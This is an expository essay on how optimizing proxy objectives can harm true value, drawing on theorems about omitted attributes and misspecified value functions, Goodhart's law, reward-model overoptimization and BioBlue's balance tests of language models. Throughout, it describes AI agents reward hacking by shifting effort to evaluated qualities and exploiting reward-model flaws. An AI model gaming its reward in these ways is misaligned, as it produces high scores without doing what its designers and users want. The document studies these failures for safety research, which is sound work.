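Both worlds improve at first because they start with unused resources. Then happiness becomes harder to increase, and the optimizer sacrifices beauty to keep increasing it. The first world ends up worse than it started, while the second keeps a small part of its gain. With a slightly lower floor for beauty, −0.3 instead of 0, the second world would also end up slightly worse than it started. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model, where true performance rose and then fell as optimization continued.

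His other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose utility has a minimum, u. Then every feasible state is worth at least u. But lowering an attribute never makes a feasible state infeasible, so the feasible states extend to minus infinity in every attribute and do not form a compact set. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get must therefore reject the condition. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utility, because unbounded utility causes problems for decisions under uncertainty.

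He illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so the best state is unchanged. The optimizer that pursues happiness also ends up at the same corner, but compactness fails.

I think the objection about floors is the more serious of the two for practical conclusions. If compactness fails only because utility has been relabelled, as here, a modified version of the theorem still holds, in which low enough floors bring utility as close as we like to its lower bound. But we can't find out how low the floors are by relabelling utility.

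### Comparing the result with the best state and with today

Neth proposes two other conditions concerning the floors that actually exist. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. When it holds, proxy optimization can't lead to a best state, because Theorem 1 puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, and so ideal loss is positive. Neth supports the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over limited resources. The omitted attributes are like people with no representative, and an ideal bargain would not leave every one of them with nothing.

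Minimal Balance fails in another of Neth's examples, where the omitted attribute takes a lot of resources to produce and counts only half as much as the other. The best feasible state has as little of that attribute as possible, so leaving it out of the objective does no harm.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition than Minimal Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that complete proxy optimization leaves the world worse than it was, so actual loss is positive. A world that starts at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because the best feasible state without beauty is worth 4.25 and the starting state is worth 6. A world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

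Actual Balance assumes that every feasible state with the omitted attribute at its floor is worse than today. This is close to assuming the conclusion, which follows once we know that the attribute will go to its floor. But to check the assumption, all we need to know about the proxy is that it omits the attribute. We can then ask whether the best feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one, which depends on how well other things can substitute for the attribute and what resources are available.

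Suppose beauty is essential, an optimizer could drive it to zero, and today's utility is above its lowest possible level. Every state without beauty has the lowest possible utility and is therefore worse than today, so Actual Balance holds. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, any proxy that omits beauty will eventually do harm if an agent optimizes it completely. Harm can also occur when no attribute is essential. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are perfect substitutes, but the world that starts at (3, 3) still loses utility.

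These two kinds of harm respond differently to growth. When happiness and beauty are perfect substitutes, more resources can remove the actual loss. If the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to anything above 65, happiness alone can exceed 6, so a world that began at (3, 3) ends up better off even without beauty. At a limit of 100, happiness reaches 6.63, which is above the starting total of 6 but well below the best feasible total of 11.29. If beauty is essential, no amount of growth can make up for losing it. The same is true under limited compensation if beauty's floor is so low that even unlimited happiness could not restore the starting utility.

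We can't predict from either condition when the harm will occur. Neth stresses that all these results concern the long run, and that predicting anything sooner would require assumptions about the path optimization takes. In the table above, someone who checked soon after optimization began would have seen only improvement.

### An agent that shares part of the objective

So far, the agent has given omitted attributes no weight. AI developers hope to train systems that give some weight to things their evaluations miss. Wang and Huang (2026) study such an agent in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing what the designer wanted. Wang and Huang adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to easy ones.

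In Wang and Huang's model, a designer wants to maximize a weighted sum of several qualities, but evaluation covers only some of them. The agent divides limited effort among all the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. Its weight on an unevaluated quality is the true weight multiplied by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's objective, drives its behaviour. The reward adds weight to the evaluated qualities. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated quality, that it puts in less whenever the ideal and actual efforts are both above zero, and that the total value is always below the best possible.

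The size of the loss depends on how the qualities combine to produce true value. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluation covers only one. Suppose also that the reward weight equals the true weight. If λ is ½, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on the evaluated quality and achieves 95 per cent of the best possible value. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 per cent of its effort there and achieves 77 per cent. As λ approaches 1, the value achieved falls towards 71 per cent of the best possible. The loss is limited because the true objective is a sum and neither quality can go below zero. If true value were instead the Cobb–Douglas function of the two qualities, the 99-to-1 split would achieve 44 per cent of the best possible value, and the loss would become total as λ approached 1.

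Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and many pairs of tools do too, because the agent might misuse one tool's output in the other. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. If evaluators can cover five qualities per tool, they cover at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and at most 10 per cent with 100.

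They conclude that distortion therefore grows too, but lower coverage need not mean a larger loss. With many equally important qualities, square-root returns and λ = ½, the agent loses 5 per cent of the best possible value when evaluation covers half of the qualities, but only 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. The agent underweights all the unevaluated qualities equally, so it still divides effort correctly among them, and the few evaluated qualities draw little effort away. Low coverage is dangerous when the agent cares about almost nothing but the evaluation. With 1 per cent coverage, the agent achieves only about 10 per cent of the best possible value as λ approaches 1.

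### Objectives that are wrong in only a few places

An objective can also include every attribute and still be slightly wrong. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent until its value function passes a test of how similar it is to the human one, and then deploy it. The more powerful the agent is, the more strongly it shifts probability towards the states it values most. They count this as a catastrophe only if true value collapses for every initial probability distribution and every optimization method that concentrates probability on the states the agent values most.

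In the first framework, the world has a finite number of states, and a value of 1 means that a state is perfect. An agent passes the test if its value function disagrees with humans about at most a share β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if humans regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic value function can pass whenever the test allows even one mistake. One such function gives the worst state a value of 1 and agrees with humans about every other state.

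In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Humans want both trains to go straight on. If one turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes. One optimizer that fits the definition multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k × value), where k is optimizing power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four outcomes start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at k = 0, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50. Expected human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01. With the correct values, it would rise to 0.87 at k = 10.

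A test that allows no mistakes is feasible for four outcomes but much harder for twenty switches, which have over a million possible settings. Theorem 4.2 is a little more encouraging. If humans regard some states as perfect and their values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic function has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, because otherwise some optimizers would settle on a perfect state. If letting both trains go straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the agent would have to be wrong about half the outcomes. People who would be fully satisfied with many different futures therefore have less to fear from this kind of error.

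In the second framework, states vary continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The testers draw states at random from some probability density, and the agent passes if the probability that its values differ from the human ones by more than a tolerance α is less than β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic function can always pass, however small α and β are and whatever the human values.

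For example, suppose each state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and humans value each state at that number, so the worst state is 0. The testers sample states uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The agent's value function matches the human one, except that it is kept between 0.05 and 0.95 everywhere outside two narrow intervals. Within 0.003 of the worst state it rises to 1, and within 0.003 of the middle it drops to 0. The drop is included only because the framework requires every value function to reach both 0 and 1. The two functions differ by more than α on at most 0.9 per cent of states, which is less than β, so the agent passes the test even though its function is highest at the worst state.

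The spike can be as thin as we like. If the spike and the drop together covered a billionth of the states, testers who checked a million random states would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting either. Requiring value functions to change gradually would rule out very thin spikes, but in many dimensions even a wide spike covers a tiny fraction of the states. With 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of the space.

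None of this depends on substitutability. The human value function can be any continuous function, including one that treats all attributes as perfect substitutes, because the agent is wrong about a particular state, not about how much one attribute is worth relative to another.

A guarantee that covered every state would be much more useful. If the agent's values are never off by more than 0.01, it can overrate the state it chooses by at most 0.01 and underrate the best state by at most 0.01, so its choice is at most 0.02 worse than the best. The proxy 0.51x + 0.49y from the earlier shopping example falls far short of this standard. It equals √(xy) at 5 units of each good, but it is off by 5.1 at (10, 0), which the assistant chooses when it optimizes the proxy. Cross (2026), in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a plain-language account of the research, accepts that closeness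 everywhere would exclude the worst value functions but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because changing the values of very few states can greatly increase the largest error.

### Every attribute named, but at the wrong rates

The third framework of Cross and colleagues is again about attributes, but the agent cares about everything that humans care about, so its value function is a tradeoff proxy. Fully optimizing a tradeoff proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which nobody could increase one attribute without reducing another. This is because the agent would increase any attribute if it could do so without reducing the others.

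However, the frontier may contain very bad states. By Theorem 6.1, when the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility at most η. In other words, for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads only to that state.

To see why, suppose we choose a state on the frontier and score every state by its largest shortfall from the chosen one in any single attribute, counted as a negative number. The chosen state scores zero, and every other feasible state scores below zero because it has less of at least one attribute. This score isn't quite a tradeoff proxy, because it doesn't change when an attribute other than the one furthest behind improves. Much of the published proof corrects this.

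Proxies with low substitutability kept the assistant away from corners in the shopping example, but this construction shows that they don't always do so. Its score allows no substitution at all, yet optimizing it leads to a corner if somebody chooses a corner as the target.

In the restaurant example of Cross and colleagues, every point on the curved edge of the feasible set is on the frontier, including the corner with the most meals and no customer satisfaction. Suppose the restaurant can choose any nonnegative values of meals m and satisfaction s with m² + s² ≤ 100, and true utility is √(ms). The proxy m + s²/40 increases with both m and s, but it is highest at 10 meals and no satisfaction, where true utility is zero.

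That proxy is rather odd, since it gives satisfaction hardly any weight when it is scarce and more when it is plentiful. More ordinary mistakes in the proxy do less damage here. Optimizing a weighted sum that counts meals twice as much as satisfaction still achieves 89 per cent of the best possible utility. The share falls to 14 per cent when the sum counts meals 100 times as much.

According to Corollary 6.1, when the value functions are strictly increasing, a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set contains a state from which moving to any other means gaining some of one attribute and losing some of another. A rhombus with corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4) contains two such states, (0, 10) and (10, 0). If true utility is x + 3y, the best state is (0, 10), worth 30, and the worst is (10, 0), worth 10. Optimizing the proxy 3x + y leads to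 (10, 0), even though the attributes are perfect substitutes in both functions. Cross and colleagues call such a feasible set possible "but not terribly natural", and they say the same of feasible sets at the other extreme, which admit no partly catastrophic tradeoff proxy.

An essential attribute makes total catastrophe possible in ordinary feasible sets, even when the objective includes every attribute. The corollary assumes that true utility rises whenever any attribute does. In the restaurant's feasible set, 5 meals with no satisfaction would then be worse than 10 meals with no satisfaction, so the corner could not be the worst state. But if satisfaction is essential, extra meals add nothing without it, and both states are equally worthless. The argument that a proxy can lead to the corner still holds, because it only requires true utility to be continuous.

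### Possible is not the same as likely

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems address only whether a ruinous value function could pass a test, not how often training would produce one. They expect that the most natural functions to pass a strong test would be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. One candidate favours simple functions, since there is some evidence that machine learning does so. But a function's simplicity depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer on which to measure the length of the function's description. According to Cross and colleagues, that choice can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

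The results about omitted attributes are stronger in this respect, because Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that leaves the attribute out, natural or not. If designers omit an essential attribute that an agent has no other use for, complete optimization ends in the same place whatever the details of the proxy. The designers would have to rely on a minimum level of the attribute that the agent cannot lower, or on the agent stopping before optimization is complete.

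## Can a proxy be ruinous even when every value can be traded?

A proxy can be ruinous even when every value can be traded, as two earlier examples show. Neth treats happiness and beauty as perfect substitutes, yet an agent that pursues only happiness can do unlimited harm if beauty can fall without limit. The value functions of Cross and colleagues are ruinous because they overrate one terrible state, whatever humans value. But the first example requires that beauty can fall very far, and the second requires an error about that particular state. Ruin would be more worrying if it followed from how little designers can convey about what they want, or from ordinary random error.

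### How much a designer would have to convey

Marklund and colleagues argue that designers cannot convey enough about what they value. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. An outcome is a whole history of observations, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1.

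They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two baselines described earlier. The upper baseline, "contemporary value", is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information. The lower baseline, "primordial value", is the best expected result from a very capable agent with an unrelated objective.

They explain the gap between the two with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. But if a superintelligent robot maximizes the score that an untrained network gives to its camera images, it will do everything it can to bring about high-scoring scenes, which may look nothing like the world we know.

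Their Theorem 1 states how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the agent's expected result to reach T. In bits, it is at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))].

Here b is primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. For each outcome, consider the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The attainability p is the highest of these averages.

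A simplified case from the same paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. One outcome in a hundred is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The agent will choose whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, the proxy needs to rank a safe outcome highest in every group. An outcome picked at random is safe with probability 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 takes at least 2.3 bits for each group, which is the value of the bracket when T is 0.5 and b is 0.01. A million groups therefore require about 2.3 million bits.

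That is only about 0.3 megabytes, or roughly the text of a short novel. Conveying it would take at least 2.3 million answers to yes-or-no questions. A large AI developer could collect that many, so these numbers alone don't make a safe objective impractical.

The requirement becomes impractically large if attainability is far lower. At one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. The baseline b matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. At one-in-a-million attainability, lowering b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the requirement from 2.3 million bits to 5.6 million.

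Marklund and colleagues expect the numbers to be enormous in practice. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An outcome in this example is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones could not be reached.

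However, the bracket in the formula measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the outcome's full description is. For the bracket to reach one terabyte when T is 0.5, b would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible records, since almost every random string of data is gibberish. But b also includes half a standard deviation, so even a minute chance that an arbitrary objective turns out well would make b far larger.

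The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a two-day blackout is terrible would learn nothing about a blackout one second longer. Human values are not independent in this way. If true utility were a CES function of ten known attributes, for example, the designer could convey it with ten weights and one elasticity. The independence assumption excludes every such function, whether or not the attributes are perfect substitutes. The theorem therefore shows that complexity alone can make a proxy ruinous, but because its model has no attributes to trade, it doesn't quite show that this can happen when all values are tradeable.

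Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer by considering outcomes that fall into known cells, with the same true reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. Their Theorem 2 then gives the same bound, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. They argue that this may hardly help, because if all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching one particular outcome in it.

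This reply depends heavily on the words "together or not at all". Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent could then reach the cell 63 per cent of the time, and the requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Much of what people want from an electricity grid, such as the lights staying on, is a broad feature of outcomes that can be achieved in many ways. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalization to future work.

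### Random error with rare extremes

Random error can also make a proxy fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat a proxy score as the sum of true value and an error, and find that the effect of strong optimization depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors shrinks. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

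For example, suppose someone generates many answers to a question and keeps those with high scores. Half of all answers have a true quality of at least 1, a quarter have at least 2, an eighth at least 3, and so on, so the average is 1. We can compare two kinds of error in the score, both independent of quality. The light-tailed error has the same distribution as quality. The heavy-tailed error is at least x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1.

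| Answers kept | Average quality with light-tailed error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Score of at least 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Score of at least 10 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Score of at least 20 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Score of at least 40 | 20.5 | 1.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works well but strong selection achieves almost nothing. Quality and error each have about a one in a thousand chance of being 10 or more. But quality has about a one in a trillion chance of being 40 or more, while error has a one in 64,000 chance. Nearly every answer that scores 40 is therefore an ordinary answer with a huge error.

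Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier, regular tail, then average true value returns to what it was without any selection as selection gets stronger. This result doesn't depend on whether values are substitutable, so it holds even when true value is a plain sum of attributes that replace each other perfectly.

They call the result catastrophic, but by the definitions used so far, the ideal loss is large and there is no actual loss, since the selected answers are no worse on average than unselected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

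The strong form can occur when errors depend on true value, as they would if the worst news articles attracted the most undeserved clicks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct such a case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. True value is never negative and averages 1, and outcomes with low true value tend to have large errors. In one version, the average true value of outcomes scoring above m falls roughly as 1/m², so it is about 0.0001 when m is 100. Stronger selection brings the average arbitrarily close to zero, the worst possible value. In this example, the average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so light-tailed errors are not always safer.

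### Staying close to the original model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the original, or base, model. They hope that a model close to the original will produce the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately.

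If the error has a heavy tail, however, a tiny change in probabilities can greatly increase the average reward. Suppose the base model's answers have a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred would add about 15 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000 would also add about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. In the second case, the model would answer as before 99.999 per cent of the time, so its average true quality would barely change unless the rare answers were extraordinarily good or bad.

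Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, however large the required gain in reward and however small the allowed divergence. They don't claim that training will usually find one, since other policies score highly too. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, we can raise true value as far as we like by relaxing the penalty.

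To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Giving the best one they found as one answer in every hundred would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and added less than 0.03 to the average reward.

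Strong selection for high scores can miss excellent answers even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on quality, as they probably do in real reward models. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error be zero for every answer with quality below −1 or above 1, and let it have a standard deviation of 2 for the answers in between. The error is then zero on average at every level of quality, and it has no heavy tail. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from answers with quality between −1 and 1, because only those can have a large error.

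Optimization may also create heavy tails that don't show up in ordinary text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that attacked a reward model by optimizing at the level of tokens. Under a KL penalty, the attack itself produced heavy-tailed rewards, and a separate "gold" reward, which stood in for the true reward, rose sharply and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off.

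The example of rare high rewards shows why the second penalty might work better. Rényi divergence gives extra weight to answers whose probability has grown enormously. At order 2, it rises from about 11.5 for the policy that targets rewards above 1,000 to about 18.4 for the policy that targets rewards above a million, while the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003.

### What happened in training

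None of the experiments on proxy optimization measures how substitutable human values are. Each treats one score, such as the share of correct answers, as the true measure of performance and tracks it while an optimizer raises a different score. They can show whether and how far true performance falls, but not whether it falls because something irreplaceable was lost.

The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of its choices to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate n answers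 and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at zero, these formulas fit the curves well:

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α describes the early gain and β the later decline. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to the starting level at twice that distance, and then falls without limit. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They directly observed a decline from a peak, but the unlimited fall is an extrapolation.

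They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Making the language model larger did not noticeably worsen the problem, though they tried only two sizes.

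Their KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model. The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth.

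*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied much simpler agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. This experiment bears most directly on substitutability because its true reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Visits to one state can therefore make up for missed visits to another at a fixed rate.

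Even when every value can be traded, optimizing a proxy can raise the true reward and then lower it. Let x and y be how often an agent visits two places, with x + y at most 10 and neither below zero. The true reward is x + 2y, but the agent optimizes 2x + y, always moving in the direction that raises this proxy fastest. If it starts at (0, 1), it first moves to (6, 4), and the true reward rises from 2 to 14. Because x + y is now 10, the agent can raise the proxy further only by trading y for x. It does so until it reaches (10, 0), where the true reward is 10. If it starts at (0, 6) instead, the true reward rises from 12 to 17.3 and then falls to 10, which is lower than at the start.

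Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and optimization settings. Their measure does not show how many runs ended below their starting level. A fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. A rule for stopping early prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world.

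Some training runs with language models have failed more severely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training reward was a proxy for correct answers. As the proxy reward rose, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent after 15 training steps to 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. On a separate set of 320 questions, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training, which is a clear actual loss. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

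*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run that rewarded a model's behaviour instead of its accuracy. Reward and accuracy rose together at first. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.5, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. They concluded that the problem was the reward.

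Sometimes the flaw in the reward is easy to describe. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologized persistently, and training collapsed. Flaws can also do harm when the model doesn't exploit them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer if that answer's proxy reward is above the model's current average but below the best answer's. True performance then levels off for a time instead of falling.

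In all of these cases, the researchers could measure true performance separately from the proxy and stop. The collapses made models in training useless, but nothing outside the experiments depended on those models.

### Keeping two needs in balance

The experiments above give the optimizer a wrong objective. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) instead told language models about several needs and tested whether they would look after all of them. It ran two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model saw the current state and its latest rewards, then chose its next action.

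Some needs were bounded, like body temperature, so too much was as bad as too little. Both models could usually keep one such need near its target. With two, they often began well and then pushed one need far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini supplied the second need in ever larger amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step. By then that need was 10,984 units above its target, while the first was only 6 below. This failure doesn't depend on substitutability, because the excess is harmful even if nothing else suffers. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post on the same tests, that the models sometimes stopped correcting one need's random drift, and once neglected both needs.

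In another task, the model had two goals, each with diminishing returns but no upper limit, and could harvest at most ten units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first goal. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. In a CES function that weighted the two totals equally, this result would be as good as an equal split if the totals were perfect substitutes, but 66 per cent as good at σ = 1 and 44 per cent as good at σ = ½.

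A hint about the need for balance helped a lot, but even with it GPT-4o mini once ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected failures without overall scores, so their tables don't show how common each kind of failure was.

The cause is also uncertain. The rewards in these tasks correctly reflected the targets and the diminishing returns, so a model that maximized them would have kept the objectives balanced. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that training teaches models to add up objectives at constant rates, which makes concentrating on a single one seem good enough. Another is that the models copy their own recent actions, so a small imbalance becomes a persistent pattern.

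Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a further test with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes. That would come closer to testing whether a model recognizes low substitutability, though the experimenters would still decide how substitutable the goods were.

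## Can manufactured goods replace nature?

Economists have disagreed for half a century about whether anything can replace nature. People burn oil, fell forests and drain wetlands, and some of what they gain goes into factories, roads and schools. Later generations inherit more factories and fewer forests, which may leave them better or worse off.

Weak and strong sustainability both treat nature as a kind of capital, a stock that yields useful things over time, as a forest yields timber and clean water. *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow et al., 2004) describes a society's "productive base" as its manufactured, human and natural capital together with its knowledge and institutions. Under weak sustainability, each generation must pass on at least as much total capital as it inherited, but it may run down any part of nature if it builds up enough of something else. Under strong sustainability,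 it must maintain natural capital regardless of how much other capital it has. Robert Solow, the economist most closely associated with the weak version, held that "we do not owe the future any particular thing" (quoted in DesRoches, 2020, *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*).

*A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) describes a range of positions whose extremes are complete substitutability and a rule that people must conserve every bit of natural capital. Even Herman Daly, a leading defender of strong sustainability, dismissed that rule as "absurdly strong".

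### Living on a finite stock

Weak sustainability grew out of economic models from the 1970s. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* warned that growth would run into physical limits. Godin, David and colleagues (2022), in *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories*, recount that critics thought the book's model too pessimistic because it left out technical progress and the substitution of capital for resources. Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal then added an exhaustible resource to the standard theory of growth. Stiglitz (1974) notes in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* that people in Malthus's day had already worried that land would limit growth.

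Their results depend on σ, which here measures how easily machines replace the resource in production. Suppose the resource is oil, and yearly output is the equal-weight CES function of the number of machines and the barrels of oil burned that year. The stock of oil is fixed, the population is constant, technology never improves and machines never wear out.

If σ is 2, an economy with 100 machines and no oil still produces 25 units a year, and it can grow by building more machines. Oil is inessential in this sense whenever σ is above 1. If σ is ½, output is always less than twice the amount of oil burned, however many machines there are. A stock of 1,000 barrels yields less than 2,000 units over the whole future, so production of 10 units a year must stop within 200 years. Total output over the whole future is finite for every σ below 1.

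At σ = 1, oil is essential, but there is no limit to how much output a barrel can yield. The outcome then depends on the weights in the Cobb–Douglas function

Y = K^α R^β,

where Y is output, K is the number of machines, R is the oil burned, and the amount of labour is fixed. In a competitive economy, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, and β is the share that goes to the owners of oil. Solow showed that consumption can stay constant for ever if α is greater than β, but not otherwise.

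For example, let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2, and let the economy start with 100 machines and 500 barrels of oil. At first it burns 10 barrels a year and produces 10 units of output a year, consuming 8 and turning 2 into new machines. Because α is twice β, doubling the number of machines cuts the oil needed for the same output to a quarter.

| Year | Machines | Barrels burned per year | Barrels left |
|---|---|---|---|
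| 0 | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 4,950 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 5 |

The economy consumes 8 units every year and never runs out of oil. If it had built no machines, the oil would have lasted 50 years at the same output. If α were 0.2 and β were 0.4, doubling the machines would save only 29 per cent of the oil, and no finite stock could last forever.

The investment of 2 units a year follows John Hartwick's 1977 rule that a society can keep its consumption constant by investing all its income from exhaustible resources in other capital. Oil earns a fifth of income in this example, so the society invests a fifth of its output. But the rule works indefinitely only if the other capital is a good enough substitute. At σ = ½, total output over all time is finite however much the society invests.

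The result at σ = 1 also depends on machines not wearing out. If 2 per cent of them broke each year, an economy with 1,000 machines would need 20 units a year to replace them, twice its entire output. Without technical progress, no constant level of consumption could then last for ever.

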